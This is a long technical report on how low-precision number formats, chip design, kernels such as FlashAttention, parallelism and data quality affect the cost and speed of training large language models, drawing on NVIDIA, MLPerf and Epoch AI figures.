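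The problem of zero gradients returned with four-bit training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that NVIDIA pretrained in NVFP4, its own four-bit format. By the end of the run, the gradient was exactly zero for 7 per cent of the parameters. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 gave about three times as many zeros as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens. The count returned to normal when the team switched to BF16. The BF16 version reached a similar count after much longer training, so four-bit arithmetic may mostly make the zeros appear sooner.

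Outliers cause a different problem. If the largest number in a matrix is 60, the software has to divide everything by 10 to fit it into FP4, and then every number smaller than 2.5 rounds to zero. Giving each small block of numbers its own scale factor means that an outlier affects only the numbers in its block. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 and restricts the scale factor to powers of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and an FP8 scale factor, plus one FP32 factor for the whole matrix.

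NVFP4's finer scale lets a block use more of the FP4 range. If the largest number in a block is just over 3, the ideal factor is just over 0.5, because dividing by it would move that number to 6, the top of the range. MXFP4 has to round the factor up to 1, so the block never uses the values 4 or 6. NVFP4 can get close to the ideal factor. Including the block scales, each NVFP4 number takes about 4.5 bits.

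NVIDIA also spreads outliers before rounding. A Hadamard transform replaces a group of numbers with scaled sums and differences of them, so that (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying the matching transform to the other matrix cancels the effect in the product, apart from rounding error. NVIDIA first flips some of the signs at random, in case an outlier pattern lines up with the transform. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the transform helped when used to calculate the weight gradients but did harm elsewhere.

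Errors can also build up in long sums. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.008, so if a weight of 1 receives a thousand updates of 0.001, every update rounds away and the weight stays at 1 instead of reaching 2. This is why the optimiser keeps its copy of the weights in FP32. For the same reason, Blackwell chips multiply FP4 numbers but add up the products in higher precision.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a reduced-precision failure in the training of NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model. To reduce network traffic, the team had started summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Two small extra modules, which learn to predict tokens further ahead, contributed gradients so small that they were lost in the BF16 sums. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss rose sharply. The team returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32, and training became stable again.

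Rounding to the nearest number can also produce a consistent bias. FP4 always rounds 2.4 to 2, so a gradient that stays near 2.4 is too small at every step. Stochastic rounding gives 2 for 60 per cent of the time and 3 for the other 40 per cent, so the average is correct. Training NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model required stochastic rounding for the gradients. But individual errors are larger, and using stochastic rounding for weights or activations made the 1.2-billion-parameter model diverge, which means its loss rose out of control.

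Even with these remedies, some layers need more bits. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, training was stable when NVIDIA kept the last four blocks of layers in BF16, but not when it kept the first four instead. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also found the end of the network most sensitive in an ablation. Its full recipe had a loss 0.59 per cent above BF16's. Leaving out stochastic rounding raised the gap to 0.66 per cent, leaving out the Hadamard transform to 0.73 per cent, and leaving out the protection for the last four layers to 0.91 per cent.

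### From eight bits to four

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known model trained in FP8. Josephson notes that the final run for this 671-billion-parameter model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. He attributes the difference to latent attention, the mixture of experts and mixed-precision training. FP8's peak speed is only twice that of BF16, so it can't explain much of an elevenfold difference, most of which must come from the mixture of experts.

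For a 2025 paper, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a four-bit format, and compared it with an FP8 version. The four-bit model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5 per cent as the learning rate fell towards the end. On MMLU-Pro, the four-bit model scored 62.58 and the FP8 model 62.62. The four-bit model was slightly ahead in mathematics but behind in coding (56.67 against 59.52), though NVIDIA suspects the coding gap is noise.

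Another experiment in the same paper suggests that closing a 1.5 per cent gap would take much more training. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both four-bit formats. The loss was about 1.5 per cent above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5 per cent above it with MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing the gap between NVFP4 and BF16 would take nearly 60 per cent more tokens. Since FP4 arithmetic on a GB200 is at most twice as fast as FP8, the net speedup would be at most about 1.3x. This is a rough calculation from one model, and the benchmark scores suggest that the practical penalty is smaller.

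NVIDIA recovered most of the difference by using higher precision for only about 6 per cent of the training run's computation. It switched the 12-billion-parameter model's forward pass (the part that makes the predictions) to BF16 for the last 18 per cent of training, which cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several four-bit training recipes and tested the result on an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts (3 billion active), both trained on 1 trillion tokens. The new recipe reduced the loss gap on both models, but most benchmark scores changed no more than they would between repeated runs. When the team put every linear layer of the dense model in FP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until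 well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first, so a short test can show that a four-bit recipe is unstable but not that it is good.

NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 to pretrain much larger models. Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters (12 billion active), trained on 25 trillion tokens. Switching to FP8 for a stretch late in training improved the loss but not the benchmark scores, so NVIDIA stayed with NVFP4 to the end. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two thirds of the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

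| Four-bit run | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% (to FP8) |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% (to BF16) |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% (to BF16) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average (to BF16) |

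The figure for Ultra is less reliable than the others because nobody trained a complete BF16 version of such a large model. Instead, NVIDIA took three checkpoints, continued training each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the loss with the main run's. In two of the tests, the gap was still growing slowly at the end, so a model trained in BF16 from the start might have been further ahead.

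Ultra diverged a second time at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, which suggests that four-bit arithmetic wasn't the immediate problem. That result doesn't rule out damage from earlier in the run, because activations in the early layers had been growing abnormally since about 7.5 trillion tokens. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate early, and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

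Other developers use four bits more sparingly. DeepSeek introduced FP4 in V4's post-training, mainly for the experts' weights. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the software rounds those weights to FP4 and then converts them to FP8 for multiplication, so the model learns to tolerate the rounding but the training arithmetic is no faster. FP4 helps when the model generates text, including during reinforcement learning. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also have four-bit experts but keep attention, the router and the embeddings in higher precision.

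### Whether the cost grows as training gets longer

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposes that training with fewer bits is like training a smaller model. It replaces N, the parameter count in the Chinchilla equation, with a lower effective parameter count. If four-bit training removed a tenth of the effective parameters, the term A/Nᵅ would rise by about 3.6 per cent (with α at 0.34), regardless of the amount of training text. The developer could compensate with a larger model, and the paper suggests that a larger model at lower precision may be the best use of compute.

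Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model after training does more harm the more data the model has seen, and that extra pretraining eventually makes the rounded model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) summarises another 2024 study, which likewise found that low-bit rounding harms fully trained models more than undertrained ones. These findings give developers who pretrain in BF16 and compress the model before release a reason to train with the rounding in place.

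*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports less favorable results for low-precision training itself. It finds that the earlier law fits poorly at very low precision, and that beyond a certain limit, more training data makes the model worse. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raise that limit.

The long NVIDIA runs show no sign of such a limit so far. The 12-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter, about 40 times the Chinchilla ratio, and its gap stayed below 1 per cent until the learning rate fell. For Ultra, the initial gap was 0.27 per cent at 5 trillion tokens and 0.28 per cent at 10 trillion. But both models had protected layers and small blocks. When Agrusa and colleagues tested different ways to round the gradients, the gap grew throughout training with every method. How much a longer run widens the gap probably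 depends more on the recipe than on the number of bits, and no theory predicts it yet. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), an attempt to start one, describes current understanding as mostly empirical.

### The ceiling on bits

Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings. Two more would reach a single bit, the limit Byrnes mentions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If each halving doubled the speed of the whole training run, the remaining gain would be 4x, which equals about 15 months of progress in training methods at the low estimate of 3x a year.

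The real gain would almost certainly be smaller. A two-bit number has one bit left after the sign, enough to distinguish two magnitudes, and a one-bit number has only the sign. Scale factors would also take up a larger share of memory. With NVFP4's blocks, a one-bit number would take up about 1.5 bits including its share of the scale factor, so memory would shrink by a factor of three instead of four. The parts of training that still need 16 or 32 bits would also take up most of the time.

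Designing the number format and the chip together can still bring gains after the number of bits stops halving. NVFP4 and MXFP4 both use four-bit numbers, but in NVIDIA's test, training with NVFP4 took about a quarter fewer tokens. FP4's speed advantage over BF16 is 1.5 times as large on the GB300 as on the GB200. For models that have already been trained, *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) describes combining FP4 with a pattern in which two of every four numbers are zero, so that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips can skip the zeros.

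These gains are also limited. Skipping half the multiplications can at most double the speed, and a format can at best lose no accuracy. Converting the protected layers to FP4 would give a one-time gain, raising the speed-up in the earlier example from 2x to 2.5x.

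## Hardware and the engineering that keeps it busy

Each generation of AI chips trains models faster than the last, partly because the chips use shorter numbers. Chips have also gained transistors, specialised circuits, faster memory and faster links to one another, and developers connect far more of them. How much of this extra speed reaches a training run depends on software engineers, who often get 40 per cent of it or less.

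### Where better hardware comes from

Smaller transistors let designers fit more circuits on a chip, but they explain only part of the improvement in AI training speed. BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022) examines results from MLPerf, a set of public benchmarks for AI hardware that began in 2018. Between MLPerf's early rounds and June 2021, higher transistor density alone would have slightly more than doubled training speed. Better software and chip design made the measured gain much larger.

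The main design change was the matrix unit, which NVIDIA calls a tensor core. It multiplies two small blocks of numbers with a single instruction, while an ordinary core needs an instruction for every few multiplications. Epoch AI finds that chips' 16-bit speed has risen by 36 per cent a year, with further gains from tensor cores and special number formats. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives 60 per cent a year since 2015 for machine-learning performance per chip, which presumably includes those gains.

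Memory and links have improved too. AI chips keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of it, and the newer B300 has 288. NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections used to join groups of eight chips and now join all 72 in a rack. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index that counts memory and links as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI built the index for running finished models, and training depends more on arithmetic.

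### Performance per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 36 to 66 per cent. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak speed of the chips sold by the money spent on them. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip scores no higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. A forecaster can therefore add most of the gain from reduced precision separately without counting it twice.

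Over the three years of data, performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from NVIDIA's Hopper chips (such as the H100) to its Blackwell chips (such as the GB200 and GB300). Since the early 2010s it has grown by about 32 per cent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. Three years of data with one big changeover are too little to show that this trend has sped up.

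Prices also complicate the comparison, because Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the price of a GB300 includes NVIDIA's large profit margin. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, and NVIDIA's GB300 offered 2.3 times.

Epoch AI's figures for the growth in energy efficiency are inconsistent. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the 40 per cent in its title. A later Epoch AI overview repeats the 40 per cent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29 per cent a year. The overview also reports that NVIDIA's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020. That is a growth rate of 32 per cent a year, which is closer to 29 per cent than to 40.

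Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 5x a year since 2020. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, developers still have to spend about 3.4 times as much. Price-performance then accounts for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate by another method that attributes 40 per cent of the growth to using more chips, 33 per cent to longer training runs and 27 per cent to better chips.

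### The same model on different chips

Peak speeds come from manufacturers' specifications, so measurements of actual training are helpful. The MLPerf Training benchmark measures how long companies take to train a specified model to a specified quality. MLCommons (2025), the consortium that runs it, added Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in version 5.0. The table shows NVIDIA's results for that model, all using 512 chips.

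| Chip | Round | Arithmetic | Minutes | Speed relative to Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 5.0 | 8-bit | 269 | 1 |
| GB200 | 5.0 | 8-bit | 121 | 2.2x |
| GB200 | 5.1 | 4-bit | about 84 | 3.2x |
| GB300 | 5.1 | 4-bit | about 64 | 4.2x |

NVIDIA reported the first two times, and the last two are derived from the speed-ups in its later account. Four-bit arithmetic and better software sped up the GB200 by up to 1.4x between rounds, with no change to the chip. The gap between the newest Blackwell result and the oldest Hopper result therefore reflects both hardware and software progress.

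The GB200 is 3.2 times as fast as the H100, but NVIDIA calculates that it gives slightly less than twice the training performance per dollar at public rental prices. MLCommons has not verified that calculation.

These benchmark runs are very short. NVIDIA reports that 8,192 GB300s finished the version 6.0 test based on DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes. That is 276 chip-hours, whereas DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million on an older chip. Even if one GB300 did the work of ten of those, the test would cover about a thousandth of the run. NVIDIA's claim that customers can compress months of training into "a matter of minutes or hours" doesn't follow from this result. A short test also reveals little about broken chips and interrupted runs, which slow developers down when training lasts for months.

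### When arithmetic is the limit and when memory is

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second and move roughly 3 trillion bytes a second to or from memory, so it can do about 333 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A step that needs more operations per byte than this is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed, while a step that needs fewer is memory-bound, meaning that moving data does.

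Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, which the chip can do in about 137 microseconds. The chip also has to read two matrices and write one. At two bytes per number, that is about 101 million bytes, which take about 34 microseconds to move. Since the chip can compute and move data at the same time, the step takes about 137 microseconds, and faster memory would not shorten it.

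Adding the same two matrices moves just as many bytes but takes only 17 million operations, which the chip can do in 0.017 microseconds. Moving the data still takes 34 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99.9 per cent of that time. Doubling the chip's peak arithmetic speed would not make the addition faster.

Large matrix multiplications are compute-bound, and most of the small operations between them are memory-bound. Engineers therefore fuse operations, so that a kernel does a small operation, such as an addition, while the numbers are still on the chip, instead of writing them to memory and reading them back. In MLPerf 6.0, NVIDIA combined fusion with a method that lets the chip run a whole training step without waiting for instructions from a CPU. Together, these sped up training by a little over 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and by 93 per cent for the much smaller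 GPT-OSS 20B. The smaller model probably gained more because its matrices are smaller, so memory traffic and waiting took up a larger share of its training time.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-known attention kernel that reduces memory traffic. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one attention head compares every token with every other, producing 67 million scores that take up 134 million bytes. A simple program writes the scores to memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. On the example chip, this traffic takes about 180 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about 34 with vectors of 128 numbers.

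FlashAttention never writes the table of scores to memory. It works like this:

1. It loads a block of queries into the small, very fast memory on the processor itself.
2. It loads a block of keys and values and calculates the scores for that block only.
3. It adds the results to a running total for each query, discards the scores, and moves on to the next block.

Attention weights must add up to one, so each weight depends on all the scores in its row. FlashAttention gets around this by keeping two running totals, one of the unscaled weights and one of the values multiplied by those weights, and dividing the second by the first at the end. It also subtracts the largest score so far to prevent overflow, and rescales both totals whenever it finds a larger score. The result is the same as standard attention's, apart from rounding.

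The queries, keys, values and outputs total only about 8 million bytes, which take 3 microseconds to move, plus some time for rereading. With FlashAttention, the step is compute-bound and takes about 34 microseconds instead of 180. FlashAttention doesn't store the scores, so it recalculates them during the backward pass. It uses more operations than the simple program but still finishes sooner.

Attention is only part of training, so the whole run speeds up by less than a factor of five. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions a threefold speed-up in some set-ups and less in others.

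### Splitting a model across chips

Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes more memory than one chip has. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimiser averages take up about 6.5 trillion bytes, which would need 23 B300s even before storing any intermediate results. Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work among chips.

**Data parallelism** gives each chip, or group of chips, a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The copies average their gradients at each step to stay identical. ZeRO saves memory by dividing the optimiser's stored values among the copies instead of keeping all of them in every copy.

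**Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrices. Each of four chips might hold a quarter of a matrix's columns and calculate a quarter of the output. The chips have to exchange results within every layer, so this works well only over the fastest links.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts the first few layers on one chip, the next few on another, and so on. The chips exchange much less data, but the last one sits idle until the first results arrive. With eight stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the basic schedule leaves each chip idle for 7/(m + 7) of the time, which is 47 per cent with eight pieces and 11 per cent with 56.

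**Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer on different chips, which creates bursts of traffic when many tokens choose the same expert.

For its 2,496-chip run in MLPerf 5.0, NVIDIA split each copy of the model across 64 chips, using 4-way tensor parallelism, 2-way splitting of the text, and 8 pipeline stages. It trained 39 copies in parallel. Each copy fitted inside one 72-chip rack, so only the gradients had to cross the slower network between racks. NVIDIA also recommends leaving some chips in each rack out of the job, so that a single failure doesn't stop the whole rack.

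With a good layout, adding chips speeds up training almost in proportion. In version 5.1, NVIDIA trained the Llama model in 18.79 minutes with 2,560 Blackwell chips and in 10 minutes with 5,120. Doubling the chips made training 1.88 times as fast, so the larger run used about 6 per cent more chip time for the same work.

### What utilisation measures

Utilisation is the number of operations the model needs, usually calculated with the formula in the first section, divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time at peak speed. The count excludes operations that FlashAttention repeats to save memory. In MLPerf 5.0, the GB200 reached up to 1,960 trillion operations a second on Llama 3.1 405B. Its rated peak for eight-bit arithmetic is about 5,000 trillion, so utilisation was about 39 per cent.

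Utilisation can fall even when training gets faster. Four-bit arithmetic doubled the GB200's theoretical peak but sped up the benchmark by only 1.4x, so utilisation fell to about 27 per cent of the new peak. Comparisons of utilisation between years are therefore unreliable unless they use the same number format.

The trend is easier to interpret on one chip and one model. NVIDIA raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations a second in three months, a gain of 27 per cent. Besides the 8 per cent from fusion, it reports 8 per cent from running communication and arithmetic at the same time, 5 per cent from faster routing of tokens, and 4 per cent from dividing work equally among the pipeline stages. These four gains compound to almost exactly 27 per cent, but NVIDIA also moved attention to eight-bit arithmetic, so some of the gains probably overlap.

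### Running to stay in place

Steven Byrnes compares keeping utilisation level to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. He guesses that such optimisation can speed up a careless first version by perhaps 20x, and one that engineers have already worked on for months by perhaps 3x. After that, there is little left to gain until the hardware changes.

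Published utilisation figures have stayed between about 30 and 55 per cent since 2019, which fits this account. They don't show that the work had little effect on the date of transformative AI, because that effect depends on what utilisation the new cluster would have had without the new engineering. If it would have been 20 per cent instead of 40, the engineers doubled the size of the training run, even though the published figure is the same as last year's.

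Without parallelism, the largest models couldn't be trained at all, even at low utilisation, because they wouldn't fit on one chip. In Grunewald and Phenicie's breakdown, using more chips contributed most to the growth in training compute, and none of that contribution could have gone into single training runs without methods for dividing the work. Giving this engineering a separate multiplier would still be the double counting that Byrnes warns against, but the work can matter a great deal for someone choosing a project.

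### How quickly hardware-specific work expires

The sixth respondent in the 80,000 Hours survey discounted work specific to today's hardware. That is right for kernel code, but the ideas behind the code often remain useful on newer chips. Dao and colleagues wrote FlashAttention for chips two generations older than Blackwell. NVIDIA rewrote the backward pass for Blackwell to make better use of the chip's registers, the tiny stores that feed its arithmetic units, and made that step 1.3 times as fast. A year later, NVIDIA wrote another version for eight-bit numbers. The original code would be a poor choice on a GB300, but every version still processes attention in blocks and keeps the table of scores out of memory.

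Parallelism methods last longer because they depend on facts that change slowly: models are larger than one chip's memory, and links between chips are slower than memory. Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism all worked on several earlier generations of hardware. When NVIDIA moved to 72-chip racks, it kept all three and changed how it assigned them to chips. The 64-chip layout will probably be obsolete once racks change size.

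Even code written for one type of chip can stay useful for years. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A kernel finished a year after a chip's release might therefore have nearly three years of frontier use ahead of it. Being specific to one chip would reduce the kernel's value only slightly if transformative AI were three years away, but if it were ten years away, almost none of the speed-up would last until then.

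Kernel research and parallelism research also need different resources. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including the FlashAttention kernel and the ZeRO parallelism method. The FlashAttention experiments used hardware capable of 2,540 trillion operations a second, equal to two or three H100s. The ZeRO experiments used about 20 times as much hardware but a negligible number of operations. ZeRO gives the same mathematical result as ordinary training, so testing it takes only a few steps, but those steps must run on many chips at once. A university group can therefore invent a new kernel, while parallelism research is easier at a company with a large cluster.

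### Hardware research as a lever on the date

A software team can put a new kernel into use within weeks, but a better chip takes years to design and then needs factories, data centres and new software. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The GB200 first appears in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of 2024, when it accounted for about a fifth of all spending on AI chips. By the second quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for about 60 per cent. But NVIDIA's first MLPerf training results using Blackwell's four-bit arithmetic came in late 2025, about a year after the first sales.

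NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips, and TSMC alone manufactures nearly all the leading ones. MLCommons (2026) received results from 24 organisations using 13 accelerators in MLPerf 6.0, but many of the organisations had built systems around NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA has competitors but is ahead of them. Genkina reports in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that AMD's newest chip in 2025 matched NVIDIA's H200, which was already a generation old. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), AMD describes results from both single machines and systems of several connected machines.

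A hardware improvement reaches many developers at once, because NVIDIA sells its chips to competing AI companies and gives them libraries with its fastest kernels. An AI company can keep a better optimiser secret, so a hardware gain advances the whole field more than the same gain inside one laboratory. NVIDIA can keep part of the benefit by raising prices, which is one reason the GB200's gain per dollar was so much smaller than its gain in speed. Google and Amazon have mostly used their own chips or rented them out, though Google has begun to sell TPUs.

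### When factories matter more than designs

A better chip design adds little if companies can't make enough of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main shortage from late 2024 to early 2025 was in advanced packaging, the process that joins the processor to its memory. The four leading American designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. As TSMC expanded, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the limit, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Advanced processor wafers were easier to get, because the four designers used only about 11 per cent of the supply and could outbid phone and PC makers for more.

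Memory also accounts for most of the spending on chip components. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the processor's share stayed at 13 to 14 per cent.

During a memory shortage, a faster chip adds less training capacity if it also needs more memory. In the MLPerf results, the GB300 trained the Llama model 4.2 times as fast as the H100, but it has 3.6 times as much HBM (288 gigabytes, against the usual H100's 80), so it was only about 1.2 times as fast per gigabyte. If HBM were the only limit, a 20 per cent increase in memory production would have added about as much training capacity as switching from the H100 to the GB300. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a shortage, because newer memory fits more gigabytes into each stack and the extra capacity is useful for running models. Still, during a shortage,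 a design that needed less memory for the same training speed would be worth more than one with a higher peak speed.

Power may become another limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, much faster than chips have become more efficient. A developer with a fixed power supply gains from a more efficient chip, even at a higher price. Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. If they are right, chip efficiency matters less than chip supply for now, and the companies expanding memory production may be doing more to increase training compute than those designing the next processor.

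## Whether training efficiency is still the main bottleneck

In 2022 the sixth respondent named cheaper training of models with world understanding as the biggest category of AGI-bottleneck work. The argument is that more effective compute predictably lowers loss, and a base model with lower loss does better at almost everything, without any new idea about intelligence. If this is enough to reach transformative AI, anything that cuts the cost of a large training run shortens the path.

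Capabilities have risen with training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points.

But progress has sped up for reasons that seem to lie partly outside pretraining. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. On the slope above, that is like going from a 3.4-fold to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute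 than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

### How much of the gain comes from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) thinks that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He compares Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He thinks their architectures are practically identical, but that Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with unlimited data of the kind it was trained on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover those.

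Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from large AI developers. The money pays doctors and scientists to write problems with worked answers, and programmers to build copies of websites like Airbnb where models can practise.

Anson Ho makes a related argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own guess is that efficiency improves 10x a year, which implies a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. But the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

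Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence. He suggested training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from both years, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a very similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in optimiser, position encoding and normalisation, among other things. The collections range from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

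They trained all 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For their scaling curves, they used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs at each point. Every run had the same tokeniser, text length and batch size. At each budget, they varied model size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Loss depends on the text, so they couldn't compare losses and instead scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

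At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x (1.51x a year), and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7x (1.24x a year). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. The gain from model recipes is not far above the 1.3x to 2.7x that Gundlach and colleagues measured between an early Transformer and a modern one. Neither estimate includes the gain from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer.

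Patel and Han think the two gains are mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But when they changed both together, the gain was only 1.57x a year. That compounds to about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) gives 44x. Either the gains overlap more than the 88 per cent suggests, or at least one of the separate figures is too high.

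A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about a millionth of the estimated compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model has room for almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and Patel and Han say frontier developers train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. To reach that many tokens with a small, clean collection, developers would have to repeat the text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

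The small scale could also make data look less important than it is. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText was large enough. Matching the 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's run would take about 3,700 passes through OpenWebText. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of better text in newer collections, but almost none of the benefit of having more of it.

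Patel and Han's other large caveat is that model research may have contributed mainly by making larger runs possible at all. As a developer adds parameters, chips and longer texts, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Mixture-of-experts layers, better placement of normalisation and FlashAttention all reduce these problems, which don't arise in a model with a few hundred million parameters. Millidge also writes, in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), that scaling works only with very careful engineering, and that this is why the field didn't discover it immediately. If an old recipe can't train a model of a given size, extra compute can't make up for that, so a compute-equivalent gain is the wrong way to measure the improvement.

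Patel and Han's experiment also leaves out synthetic text and the answers that developers buy from experts. Most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection can improve a fixed stock only so much. How long data can keep improving pretraining therefore depends on whether synthetic text can enlarge the stock without making models worse.

Better data also makes training more efficient, so the result is a reason to work on datasets instead of optimisers, but it does not suggest that training efficiency has stopped mattering.

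### What models learn after pretraining

Developers train reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. This works best in fields such as mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

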